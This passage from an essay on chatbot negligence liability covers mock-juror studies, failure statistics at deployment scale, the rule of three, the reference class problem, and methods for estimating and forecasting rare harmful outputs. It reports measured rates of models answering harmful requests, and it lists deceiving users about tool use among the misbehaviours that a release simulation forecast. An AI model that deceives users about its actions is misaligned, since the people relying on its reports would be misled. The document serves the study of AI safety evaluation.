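Other experiments have found more leniency towards machines. Longoni and colleagues cite research in which consumers reacted less badly to harm from a brand's algorithm than from its staff, people found it more permissible for a self-driving car than for a human driver to hurt a pedestrian, and discrimination by an algorithm caused less outrage than discrimination by a person. Whether people judge machines more harshly than humans evidently depends a great deal on the scenario.

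A machine also can't be a defendant, and blame placed on it doesn't necessarily pass to the company that made it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 199 Americans acted as jurors in two cases involving generative AI. They first divided fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the organisation that had deployed it. A third assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again. Much of the AI's share often moved to the victim and the user. If real jurors did the same, their harsh view of the machine could reduce the victim's compensation.

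In the last phase, a calculator showed participants how much money their percentages would mean. Some learned of a rule under which compensation changes abruptly once fault passes a threshold. Few changed their findings in response, but those who did tended to justify the change with a new argument about the facts. Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors may similarly have decided on blame first and then chosen a flood risk estimate to match.

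### The missed brain bleed

A 2025 study in *NEJM AI* by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues came closer to testing whether an AI's error rate changes a negligence verdict. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public judged a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist. The radiologist had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or cancer in the chest of a patient who died after the delay in treatment.

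AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 652 participants to five versions of the brain bleed case and 682 to five versions of the cancer case. One version of each case didn't mention AI. In two versions, an AI program also found nothing on the scan, and in the other two it flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed.

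Some participants also learned one of the AI's error rates, which the researchers had set. If the AI had found nothing, these participants learned that 1% of its all-clear results are wrong (its false omission rate). If it had flagged the abnormality, they learned that 50% of its alarms are false (its false discovery rate). All participants then answered whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as a verdict for the patient's side.

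| What participants learned about the AI | Verdicts against the radiologist, brain bleed | Verdicts against the radiologist, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI in the case) | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It flagged it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

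With no error rate disclosed, an AI that had caught the bleed raised the share of verdicts against the doctor by 16.6 percentage points compared with the version without AI. An AI that had missed it lowered the share by 6.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). Part of the rise is reasonable, because the alarm was a warning at the time and is evidence that the bleed was visible on the scan. The small effect of the AI's miss is harder to justify, since a miss suggests that the bleed was hard to see.

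Disclosing an error rate reduced verdicts against the doctor in all four comparisons. For the brain bleed, the reductions were 16 and 24.1 points, too large to attribute to chance with about 130 people in each group. For the cancer, they were 7.1 and 5.6 points, which could well be due to chance. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the two conditions and their outcomes as differing in severity. Jurors evidently don't always ignore an error rate when a patient has been injured, but the weight they give it seems to vary by case.

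Bernstein thinks people tend to assume "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", and that telling them an error rate makes them more forgiving of human mistakes because it reminds them that any reader of scans will sometimes miss things. A simpler explanation is that participants used the numbers as evidence. If only 1% of the AI's all-clears are wrong, its all-clear supports the doctor's reading. If half its alarms are false, the doctor had less reason to heed one. Both explanations fit the results because the researchers tried only one value of each rate. Raising the false omission rate from 1% to 20% would help distinguish them. Participants who treat the rate as evidence should then give less weight to the AI's agreement with the doctor, while those who only need reminding that AI is fallible should be at least as lenient as before.

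The 1% figure is also less reassuring than it seems. If ten of 1,000 scans show a bleed, a program that declared every scan clear would be wrong ten times in 1,000, a false omission rate of 1%, without ever finding a bleed. A juror would need to know how common bleeds are among the scans to infer much about the program's skill from the figure, so people can respond to a rate and still misunderstand it.

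Every participant knew the abnormality was there, so the experiment does not measure hindsight bias, although that bias is an obvious concern in radiology. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to persuade jurors to excuse a missed lesion once someone has pointed it out and they can see it. Any such bias was presumably present in all five groups, so it probably does not explain the differences between them.

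These results are hard to apply to AI developers, mainly because the defendant was a doctor. A doctor uses the AI as a second opinion, so evidence that it is often wrong makes ignoring it more excusable. For a developer, the error rate describes its own product. A false discovery rate of 50% could count against the company, and even a rate of 1% would show that it knew about the failures. The results therefore don't show whether disclosing the error rate would help or hurt a developer.

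In 2026, the same team published a follow-up in *Nature Health*, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, which again put a radiologist on trial. The experiment, with 282 participants, tested whether the radiologist's own behaviour affects perceived liability, and Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that it did. But AJMC (2026) points out that nobody knows whether reading a scan twice would also protect the doctor when the AI misses the abnormality.

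### Why a small rate may not register

Error rates of 1% and 50% are easy to grasp, but a chatbot might fail seriously only 0.001% of the time, and people's reactions to a rate that small depend a lot on how it is worded.

For *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor sent questionnaires to all 1,487 members of an American association of forensic psychiatrists and received 409 replies. The clinicians read summaries of real psychiatric patients and judged how likely each was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. They considered a patient much more dangerous when the risk was given as "2 out of 10" than as "20%". *Communicating Violence Risk*, a later survey of 226 clinical psychologists, reports that clinicians in the earlier research were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital when they read "20 out of 100 patients" than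 "20% likely".

Slovic and colleagues attribute the difference to frightening images. "Two out of ten" invites a reader to picture two violent people, and a percentage doesn't. If they are right, a percentage is likely to influence a juror less than a transcript. A juror who has read a harmful conversation line by line has a detailed picture of the failure, but nothing comparable for the 99,999 conversations in which nothing went wrong. Rewording the rate as "one in 100,000" might not help the company either, because it invites jurors to picture the one harmful conversation.

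In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* (2004), Koehler and Macchi developed a related theory that people give more weight to an unlikely event when they can easily imagine examples of it. Their mock jurors read about a murder in which the suspect's DNA matched blood from the scene. One person in 100,000 would match by coincidence. Some jurors read about the chance that the suspect would match if the blood weren't his, and others about the proportion of people in the town who would match. The town had either 500 or 5,000,000 inhabitants.

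As Koehler and Macchi (2009), in *Comments on "Getting Scarred and Winning Lotteries"*, explain, examples should come to mind only if the wording directs attention to many people and

group size × rate > 1.

In the large town, the expected number of matches is 5,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 50, so a juror can imagine 50 other people who match and may doubt that the suspect is guilty. In the small town, the expected number is 0.005, so the juror has no other matching person to imagine. The theory predicts that town size makes no difference when the wording concerns only the suspect. The jurors' judgments were consistent with these predictions.

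Lawyers in a chatbot case could change the wording in the same way, though no one has tested the effect with AI. A company could say that this user had a 0.001% chance of receiving a harmful reply. The claimant could say that one in 100,000 of the service's five million users would receive one, and leave the jury to imagine 49 other victims. Those imagined people would help the claimant, whereas in the murder case they helped the defendant.

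Newell, Mitchell and Hayes (2008) challenged Koehler and Macchi's theory with three experiments on lotteries, a game show and medical treatments. People's judgments depended on whether a risk was given as a frequency or a probability, but not on whether the group was large enough to produce examples. Koehler and Macchi reply that the wording in those experiments concerned a single person or ticket, where their theory predicts no effect, and that the 1% risks were too high to count as rare. Their objection to the wording is reasonable, but they also concede that frequencies may have had an effect in their own experiment (p = 0.077). The explanation is therefore less secure than the observation that wording matters. An earlier experiment by Koehler, reported in Times Higher Education, supports that observation. When percentages drew attention to the suspect, 56% of mock jurors thought him 99%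 likely to be the source of the DNA, compared with 10% when frequencies drew attention to other people who might match.

Jurors can still use an error rate when it bears directly on the evidence. *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?* describes two simulated DNA cases, one judged by undergraduates and the other by members of a county jury pool. Participants' judgments of guilt and verdicts changed appropriately with the chance that a match had been falsely reported, but they overvalued the DNA evidence when that chance was high compared with the chance of a coincidental match. These results count against the idea that jurors ignore error rates. However, a laboratory's error rate bears on who committed a crime, while a chatbot's failure rate bears on how careful a company was.

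### Mock jurors and chatbot transcripts

No mock-juror experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given participants a chatbot transcript and varied the failure rate they heard. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* deals with generative AI, but it varies the rules for dividing fault and paying compensation. The closest evidence on chatbot conversations is an opinion survey by DOAR (2026), a firm that advises lawyers on trials. It asked just over 1,000 Americans about suicides that followed conversations with chatbots, and two-thirds supported holding AI companies liable. Because the survey asked about such deaths in general, it doesn't measure how people would vote after reading one particular conversation, or whether hearing that millions of other conversations had ended harmlessly would change their minds.

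## From a small chance per query to near-certain harm across a deployment

A company defending a claim might tell the jury that its chatbot gives a harmful reply only once in a million queries. The claimant could answer that a popular chatbot handles a million queries in under a minute. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day (UNU, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*), or about a million every 35 seconds. The number of users has grown since, and OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had passed one billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026).

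The company is talking about the per-query probability, the chance that one query produces a harmful output. The claimant is talking about the deployment-scale probability, the chance of at least one harmful output across all queries in a period of use. The first can be tiny even when the second is close to 100%.

### Adding up small chances

Suppose that every query has the same chance *p* of producing a harmful output, and that a failure on one query doesn't change the chance of a failure on another. One query then passes without harm with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* queries do so with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one harmful output is therefore

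1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

and the expected number of harmful outputs, meaning the average over many such periods, is *np*. With *p* at one in a million, the results are as follows.

| Queries | Expected harmful outputs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

In the second row, the expected number of failures is 1, but the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The average is 1 because some periods have two or more failures (26%) and others have none (37%). *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figures in a footnote and approximates 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> as *np*, which is 1. That approximation works when *np* is small, as in the first row, but here it gives a probability of 1 instead of 63%. The slip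 doesn't affect the paper's main point, which concerns services that answer billions of queries a day.

Their experiments show that small chances of harm also add up when a single prompt is repeated. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available, safety-trained models. When the software always chose the top-scoring token, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

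Real queries aren't equally risky, since a request for a pasta recipe is less likely to go wrong than a question about a maximum dose. If query *i* has its own chance *p<sub>i</sub>*, the chance of at least one harmful output is

1 − ∏(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)

where the product runs over all *n* queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the aggregate risk, and they observe that much of it often comes from the few queries with the highest chances. The expected number is now the sum of the *p<sub>i</sub>*. Concentrating the risk makes surprisingly little difference to the chance of at least one failure. Take a million queries whose chances add up to 1. If all are equal, the result is 63%, and if a hundred of them carry 1% each and the rest carry nothing, it is still 63%. It rises noticeably only when single queries become very likely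 to fail. Two queries at 50% each, for example, give 75%.

Correlation between failures matters more. Everyone who uses a chatbot on a given day may depend on the same weights, hidden instructions and safety filter, so one fault can affect them all. Suppose a chatbot with a million queries a day is harmless on 99% of days, but on the other 1%, at random, a fault raises its failure rate to one in 10,000. The average is still one failure per million queries, or one a day. But the chance of any harm on a particular day is 1%, compared with 63% if failures were independent, and a bad day brings about a hundred failures. Over a year, the chance of at least one bad day is 97%. Correlation therefore delays and concentrates the harm but doesn't make it much less likely in the long run. It may also change what the company could have known, because the first few failures on a bad day are a warning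 of the rest.

All these results depend on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies measured failure rates by query volume under three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus any other answer that isn't a refusal, and both of those plus gibberish. Of the models tested, GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time, while Gemma produced almost none but gave non-refusing answers 14.14% of the time. Over a million queries, those rates amount to 61,000 and 141,400 events, which a lawyer could count as failures or leave out.

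### What a clean test record can rule out

Before release, a developer can run a model on test prompts and count the harmful replies. Jones and colleagues say such tests usually use hundreds to thousands of queries. If a test of 3,000 queries produces no harmful replies, the failure rate may be zero, or it may just be too low for the test to detect.

Statisticians handle this by asking how high the rate could be before a clean record became implausible, which by convention means a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 and solving gives

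*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons at a time when some were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications at all. Drug companies use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

If a system has no failures in 3,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is therefore about one in 1,000. At 2 billion queries a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean about 2 million failures daily. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviews eight widely used sets of test prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. The table includes that set and AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 prompts.

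| Tests with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 2 billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 in 174 | 11.5 million |
| 2,100 | 1 in 701 | 2.9 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 2,000 |
| 6 billion | 1 in 2 billion | 1 |

The last row would take three days of the service's entire traffic, with a reliable check on every reply. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) treats plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Researchers are therefore trying to forecast rare failures from small tests.

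A claimant's lawyer could easily misuse these bounds. Two million failures a day is the most that the test record allows at the 95% level, and the likely number may be far lower. After 3,000 clean tests, Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 1 in 3,002, a third of the upper bound. The Jeffreys prior, a different starting assumption about the failure rate, gives about 1 in 6,000. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn about this kind of disagreement, and add that choosing the 95% bound to be conservative may backfire when someone later uses it to make a decision. A court that uses the upper bound as the probability in the Hand formula will overstate the expected harm, perhaps several times over, and may find a company negligent for omitting a precaution that wasn't worth its cost. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating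 safety signals* notes a similar problem in drug regulation, where the rule of three can make a side effect that nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is.

The bound can also be too optimistic, since it assumes that the tests are independent. Developers often write many test prompts as variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. Kaur uses a standard correction,

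effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 tests are worth roughly 880 independent ones.

Independence matters again when a company relies on two safeguards. Suppose it tests a model and a separate safety filter 3,000 times each and neither fails. Multiplying the two bounds gives a chance of at most one in a million that a harmful reply gets past both, but this is valid only if the filter is no more likely to fail on the prompts that defeat the model. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound that doesn't need this assumption. It depends on the total number of tests, here 6,000, and comes to one in 2,000, the same bound the company would get by testing the combined system 6,000 times without a failure.

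A clean test record on one kind of prompt also doesn't establish an upper bound on the failure rate for another. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. A developer can't apply a bound from test prompts to real queries without some reason to think that the model behaves alike on both. Kaur acknowledges that these test sets imitate attackers, so they may still resemble malicious traffic.

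Since foreseeability concerns kinds of harm, a developer may also want to know how likely users are to meet a kind of failure that no test has produced. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that the developer keep testing and updating an upper limit on the chance that the next query produces a new kind of failure, then stop once the limit falls below a threshold chosen beforehand. Nobody can know in advance how many tests this will take, because a system might have so many rare failures that almost all of them remain unseen. At 2 billion queries a day, even a threshold of one in a million would allow 2,000 failures a day of kinds that testing had missed.

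### One failure as evidence of carelessness

Suppose two models have each answered a billion queries. The first gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 queries, so it has probably given about 100,000 of them. The second does so once in 100 million queries and has probably given about ten. The chance of at least one harmful reply is practically 100% for the first model and 99.995% for the second, so a lawyer who presents a single harmful transcript has shown only what was almost certain to be true of either model.

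The likelihood ratio is the usual measure of how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second, which here is 1/0.99995, or 1.00005. If someone initially thought the defendant's model was equally likely to be the better or the worse one, learning that a harmful transcript exists should raise their estimate of the chance that it is the worse one from 50% to 50.001%.

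Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, defends the use of outcomes in court on the same reasoning. She argues that a bad outcome is relevant to the extent that it was more likely under one side's account of events than under the other's. One of her examples is *Sherrod v. Berry*, in which a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat and turned out to be unarmed. Most of the appeal judges thought this irrelevant because the officer couldn't have known it. The dissenters thought it could help a jury decide how the driver had moved. They had a point, since a man with no gun is less likely to move as if he were drawing one. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, also distinguishes hindsight bias from the rational use of an outcome to judge what somebody else believed. So a juror who learns something from a harmful transcript isn't necessarily biased, but after a billion queries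 a juror can learn very little from the mere fact that one exists.

One failure in a small pilot of a thousand queries would be much stronger evidence that the company had used the worse model, even if the transcript were the same word for word. The chance of such a failure would be 9.5% with the worse model and 0.001% with the better one, a likelihood ratio of about 9,500.

A test result that includes a failure can even count in a model's favour. Kaur compares two possible failure rates, 1% and 0.5%, for a model tested on 520 prompts. Exactly one failure is about seven times more probable at the lower rate, because a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times on average. A jury that heard about the one failure but not the 520 tests would probably count it against the model.

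Courts see only cases in which someone was harmed, so every case includes a harmful output, whatever the model's failure rate. The claimant can reasonably object that she was 10,000 times more likely to be harmed by the worse model, so the fact that she was harmed seems to be strong evidence that she was using it. It would be if the court had picked a user at random and then discovered that the chatbot had harmed her, but she is in court because she was harmed.

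A failure reaches court only if it harms someone who then sues. Rasmusen (1995) points out that lawsuits are not a random sample of disagreements, because people are more likely to sue when they expect to win, and asks whether courts should be more generous to claimants for that reason. With chatbots, the answer could depend on how many harmed users sue. If one in 1,000 does, the worse model's 100,000 failures lead to about a hundred lawsuits, while the better model has only a 1% chance of facing even one. The worse model is then about 100 times as likely to face at least one lawsuit. If every harmed user sues, the existence of a lawsuit doesn't help a court tell which model it is dealing with. A court is unlikely to know which of these scenarios is closer to the truth. Even if it did, the lawsuit would be evidence only about the failure rate, and a developer can take reasonable care and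 still have a model that fails more often than a rival's.

Schauer and Zeckhauser (2011) argue in *The Trouble with Cases* that the cases that attract attention tend to be unrepresentative, and that judges immersed in one are liable to assume others are like it. They compare this to someone who has just heard about a fatal rattlesnake bite and so overestimates how many people die from rattlesnakes compared with bee stings. They object to courts making general policy from single disputes, but accept that a court should focus on the particular parties when it decides who is liable. That division is hard to maintain for a chatbot, because the same model and settings serve every user. A court that finds a filter too lax is judging it for every conversation the filter handled, even though the court may have seen only one of them.

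### Choosing the reference class

The two sides in a lawsuit will usually disagree about which queries to count when calculating the failure rate. This group, called the reference class, could be all queries or only those from users in crisis.

Suppose all of a chatbot's harmful replies come from one type of query. This type makes up one query in 10,000, and each query of the type has a 1% chance of a harmful reply. The overall failure rate is

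1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

An investigator who knows the type of query involved can correctly put the failure rate at 1%, while the company can correctly put it at one in a million across all its traffic.

The choice between them can settle a negligence claim. Suppose each harmful reply does $1 million of damage, and a human reviewer who charges $20 per query would have caught it. The expected harm across all queries is $1 per query, so not paying for reviews is reasonable under the Hand formula. Within the dangerous type, the expected harm is $10,000 per query, and refusing to spend $20 looks reckless. But a company that doesn't know which type is dangerous can't buy reviews for that type alone.

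Knowing the dangerous type of query also reduces the testing needed. A developer who knows it needs 300 tests of that type for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, while one who tests queries at random needs 3 million. If there are 10,000 equally common types and any of them might be the dangerous one, running 300 tests on each also takes 3 million. An investigator who starts from the harmful transcript already knows which type to test, and may honestly report that a few hundred tests would have exposed the problem.

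Using the 1% is legitimate if the developer could have identified the type beforehand, from information it had or should have gathered. Queries that mention suicide are an obvious example, because anyone designing a chatbot for the public could name them as a risk before seeing any failures. Types raised in earlier complaints also qualify. If the only reason for singling out a type is that the harm happened there, using its rate is hindsight. Suppose the dangerous queries turn out to be those in which a user pastes in a recipe, switches language and then asks about a dose. Once an investigator has described that combination, it sounds like something a careful engineer would have tested, but beforehand it was one of countless possible combinations.

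An investigator can also keep narrowing the class, from queries by users in crisis to only those sent late at night, then to only those that also followed a long conversation, until just the claimant's query is left. The observed failure rate in that class is 100%, which is useless for deciding what anyone should have expected.

Always choosing the narrowest class with enough data would not remove the difficulty, because classes can overlap without either containing the other. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, define the problem as a case belonging to two classes, neither inside the other, that have different rates. They illustrate it with a version of an old puzzle in which 1,000 people attended a rodeo but only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred, the only Canadian Scout, has a 99% chance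 of being a gatecrasher if one counts everybody, 10% if one counts Scouts and 33% if one counts Canadians. (These totals add up only if Alfred paid, but a court can't expect to have figures that settle the question.) Similarly, a chatbot user might have had a very long conversation about cooking, when very long conversations have a high failure rate and conversations about cooking have a low one. If hardly anyone else has had very long conversations about cooking, the data won't show which rate applies to her.

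Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the difficulty affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief, so the parties can't avoid it by not talking about frequencies. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* explains that if no principle favours one class over another, each side can manipulate the result in court by picking the class that suits it. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022) summarises two responses from legal scholars. Allen and Pardo think the problem limits the value of statistical models in court, while Cheng suggests borrowing from model selection, the methods statisticians use to choose between competing models of the same data. Many of those methods penalise complexity, so a class that takes a dozen conditions to describe would have to predict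 failures much better than a simple one to be worth using. That would favour the class of queries that mention suicide over the recipe combination.

Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about predictions made in large numbers. If one model predicts risk from a conversation's length and another from its topic, and they often disagree, an analyst can check what happened in the cases where they disagree. At least one model will prove wrong and can be corrected. A developer with millions of logged conversations could do this before anyone sues, but a court with only one conversation can't. Even for the developer, if failures are as rare as one in a million, the cases where the models disagree might include too few failures to test them.

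## Failure rates measured before release, after release and by rerunning an incident

A failure rate bears on breach only if the developer could have known it, at least roughly, before the harm. That depends on when methods for measuring it became available and how well they work. A textbook from 1951 could not make Dr Graham careless in 1947, and a company that released a chatbot in 2023 could not have used methods published in 2025 and 2026, although the statistics behind them are much older.

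### Asking the same thing 10,000 times

The most direct way to find a rare failure is to repeat a request until the model fails. Angell and colleagues did this with their 313 harmful requests on five models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Requests that got a harmful answer when asked once | Requests that got at least one in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
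| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A developer that sent each request once would have counted five failures from Llama-3.1-8B and three from Phi-4, too small a difference to draw a conclusion from. After 10,000 answers to each request, the gap between the models was 47 percentage points.

Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0% is the share of requests that failed at least once, so a request counts the same whether it failed once or 5,000 times. A jury could easily mistake it for the failure rate across all the answers, which would be about one in 13,500 if each of those requests had failed exactly once. All the requests were harmful, so the figures don't measure how often a patient who asks an innocent question is told a dangerous dose.

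An automated grader decided which answers were harmful. With this many answers per request, a grader that wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of the requests. But errors at that rate should have affected every model, and Olmo-3-7B reached only 17.9%, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of Llama's result.

### Estimating a rare failure from a few hundred samples

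Few developers can generate 10,000 answers to every test prompt. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events.

Five fair dice all land on six once in 7,776 throws on average, so 500 throws will almost certainly produce no example. Dice loaded to show a six half the time all land on six once in 32 throws, or about 16 times in 500. That is 243 times as often as with fair dice, so an experimenter who wants the rate for fair dice counts each occurrence as 1/243 of a success. The expected average per throw is then 1/32 × 1/243, which is exactly 1/7,776.

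For a language model, the loaded dice are an altered copy that gives harmful answers more often. If the altered copy produces answers *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>k</sub>*, the estimated chance of harm is

(1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) × *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>*)/*q*(*x<sub>i</sub>*)

where *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, *p* is the probability of that answer under the original model, and *q* is its probability under the altered copy. Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate a chance of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, where plain sampling would show no failure at all 95% of the time.

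The method works well only if the altered copy fails in the same ways as the original. If the original has two kinds of harmful answer and the altered copy almost never produces the second, most estimates will omit the second kind and be too low. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request, which is too few to confirm a rate much below one in 10,000.

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) ran a larger check in *PosteriorBench*. They drew 50 million answers to each of 20 ordinary prompts from a small model, a billion in all, and labelled them for simple behaviours such as swearing. This gave them reliable rates down to one in 100,000 and thousands of real examples to compare with each sampling method's output. No method they tested, including versions of Angell and colleagues' samplers, both used little compute and accurately reproduced the way the original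 model fails. The methods that used little compute stopped improving after about 100,000 uses of the model. Training a copy on real examples of the failure eventually worked better, but collecting the examples meant sampling the original model until it failed, which takes the compute these methods are meant to save.

The comparison used one small model, answers of at most 50 tokens, and behaviours that a text search can detect. It also measured how representative the sampled failures were, but a court would care more about the estimated failure rate, which can be roughly right even if the samples are unrepresentative. Xun and colleagues also left out some methods, including one by Liu and colleagues (2026) that trains a sampler in stages towards answers that score progressively higher on a harm classifier. They excluded it because it needs a graded score and they allowed only yes or no.

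A precise estimate for one prompt may still be of little use, because users don't all type the same words. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a prompt, even with no attempt to trick the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A developer could therefore measure a failure rate of one in a million for its own wording of a question while the rate for a customer's wording was one in a thousand.

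### Forecasting the riskiest query

To get around the problem of wording, Jones and colleagues forecast how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set. The riskiest of 100,000 queries is likely to be riskier than the riskiest of 1,000, just as the tallest person in a city is likely to be taller than the tallest in a village. Extreme-value theory, which engineers also use to plan for floods, describes how such maximums grow with the size of the set.

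Jones and colleagues first measure each test query's chance *p* of producing the harmful output, even if the model has never produced it. They convert the ten highest chances to scores with the formula −log(−log *p*) and fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of the number of queries. They then extend the line to forecast the highest chance among a larger number of queries. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent of the highest chance by the same fraction. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries fails once in a million tries (10<sup>−6</sup>) and the riskiest of 1,000 fails once in 10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, so it should shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

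| Number of queries | Chance of failure for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

A developer with these results would probably have seen no harmful output in testing, but would have reason to expect one in real use. A company that runs such a forecast therefore can't cite its clean test record as proof that the harm was unforeseeable.

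For requests seeking dangerous chemical or biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the query-set sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts of the riskiest query's chance of failure were that close. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have missed by a factor of thousands. Errors that large may matter little when both the forecast and the true risk are tiny.

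Even a tenfold error in the forecast can change the result of the Hand formula. If a failure would do $1 million of damage and the forecast chance is one in 1,000, the expected harm is $1,000. But the true chance could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100, which puts the expected harm between $100 and $10,000. A $500 precaution is worth buying at the high end of that range but not at the low end.

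The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes the scores follow a bell curve, so they erred towards caution more often. The forecasts also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which is hard to guarantee when a company writes its own tests. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured the chance of one particular harmful text or keyword, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling. Measuring the chance of any answer that would do the same harm takes much more computation.

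### Forecasts checked against real use

OpenAI avoids the mismatch between tests and real queries by testing new models on old ChatGPT conversations, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The company takes a sample of conversations, cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader counts misbehaviour in these replies, and the company uses the count to forecast misbehaviour after release. The same grader later counts misbehaviour in real traffic, so anyone with access to both counts can check the forecast.

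The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with personal identifiers removed. It excludes business accounts, programming tools and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving users about the use of tools. They froze the forecasts before they looked at the real rates, which protects against hindsight. But they had updated their method after GPT-5.4's release, so the final forecasts don't show exactly what OpenAI knew on release day.

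The correlation between forecast and real rates, calculated on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91 across 60 pairs of rates, 20 for each of three models. The researchers made the comparison in retrospect for the two earlier models. Some kinds of misbehaviour are many times more common than others, so a forecaster who knew only which kinds were common would probably also have achieved a high correlation.

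In a harder test, which the researchers had committed to in advance, the simulation did not beat the simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it (p = 0.66). The simulation gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Williams and colleagues explain that many rates hardly changed between models, and that the simulation's fixed bias mattered most for those rates. Among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation gave the better forecast for 8.

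If last year's rate predicts this year's about as well as an elaborate simulation does, a claimant could argue that a company that keeps logs already has a reasonable forecast and can't easily plead that the rate was unknowable. However, Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour often changed more during one model's period of use than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because the company revised the hidden instructions. A rate measured in March may therefore be a poor guide to a harm in July.

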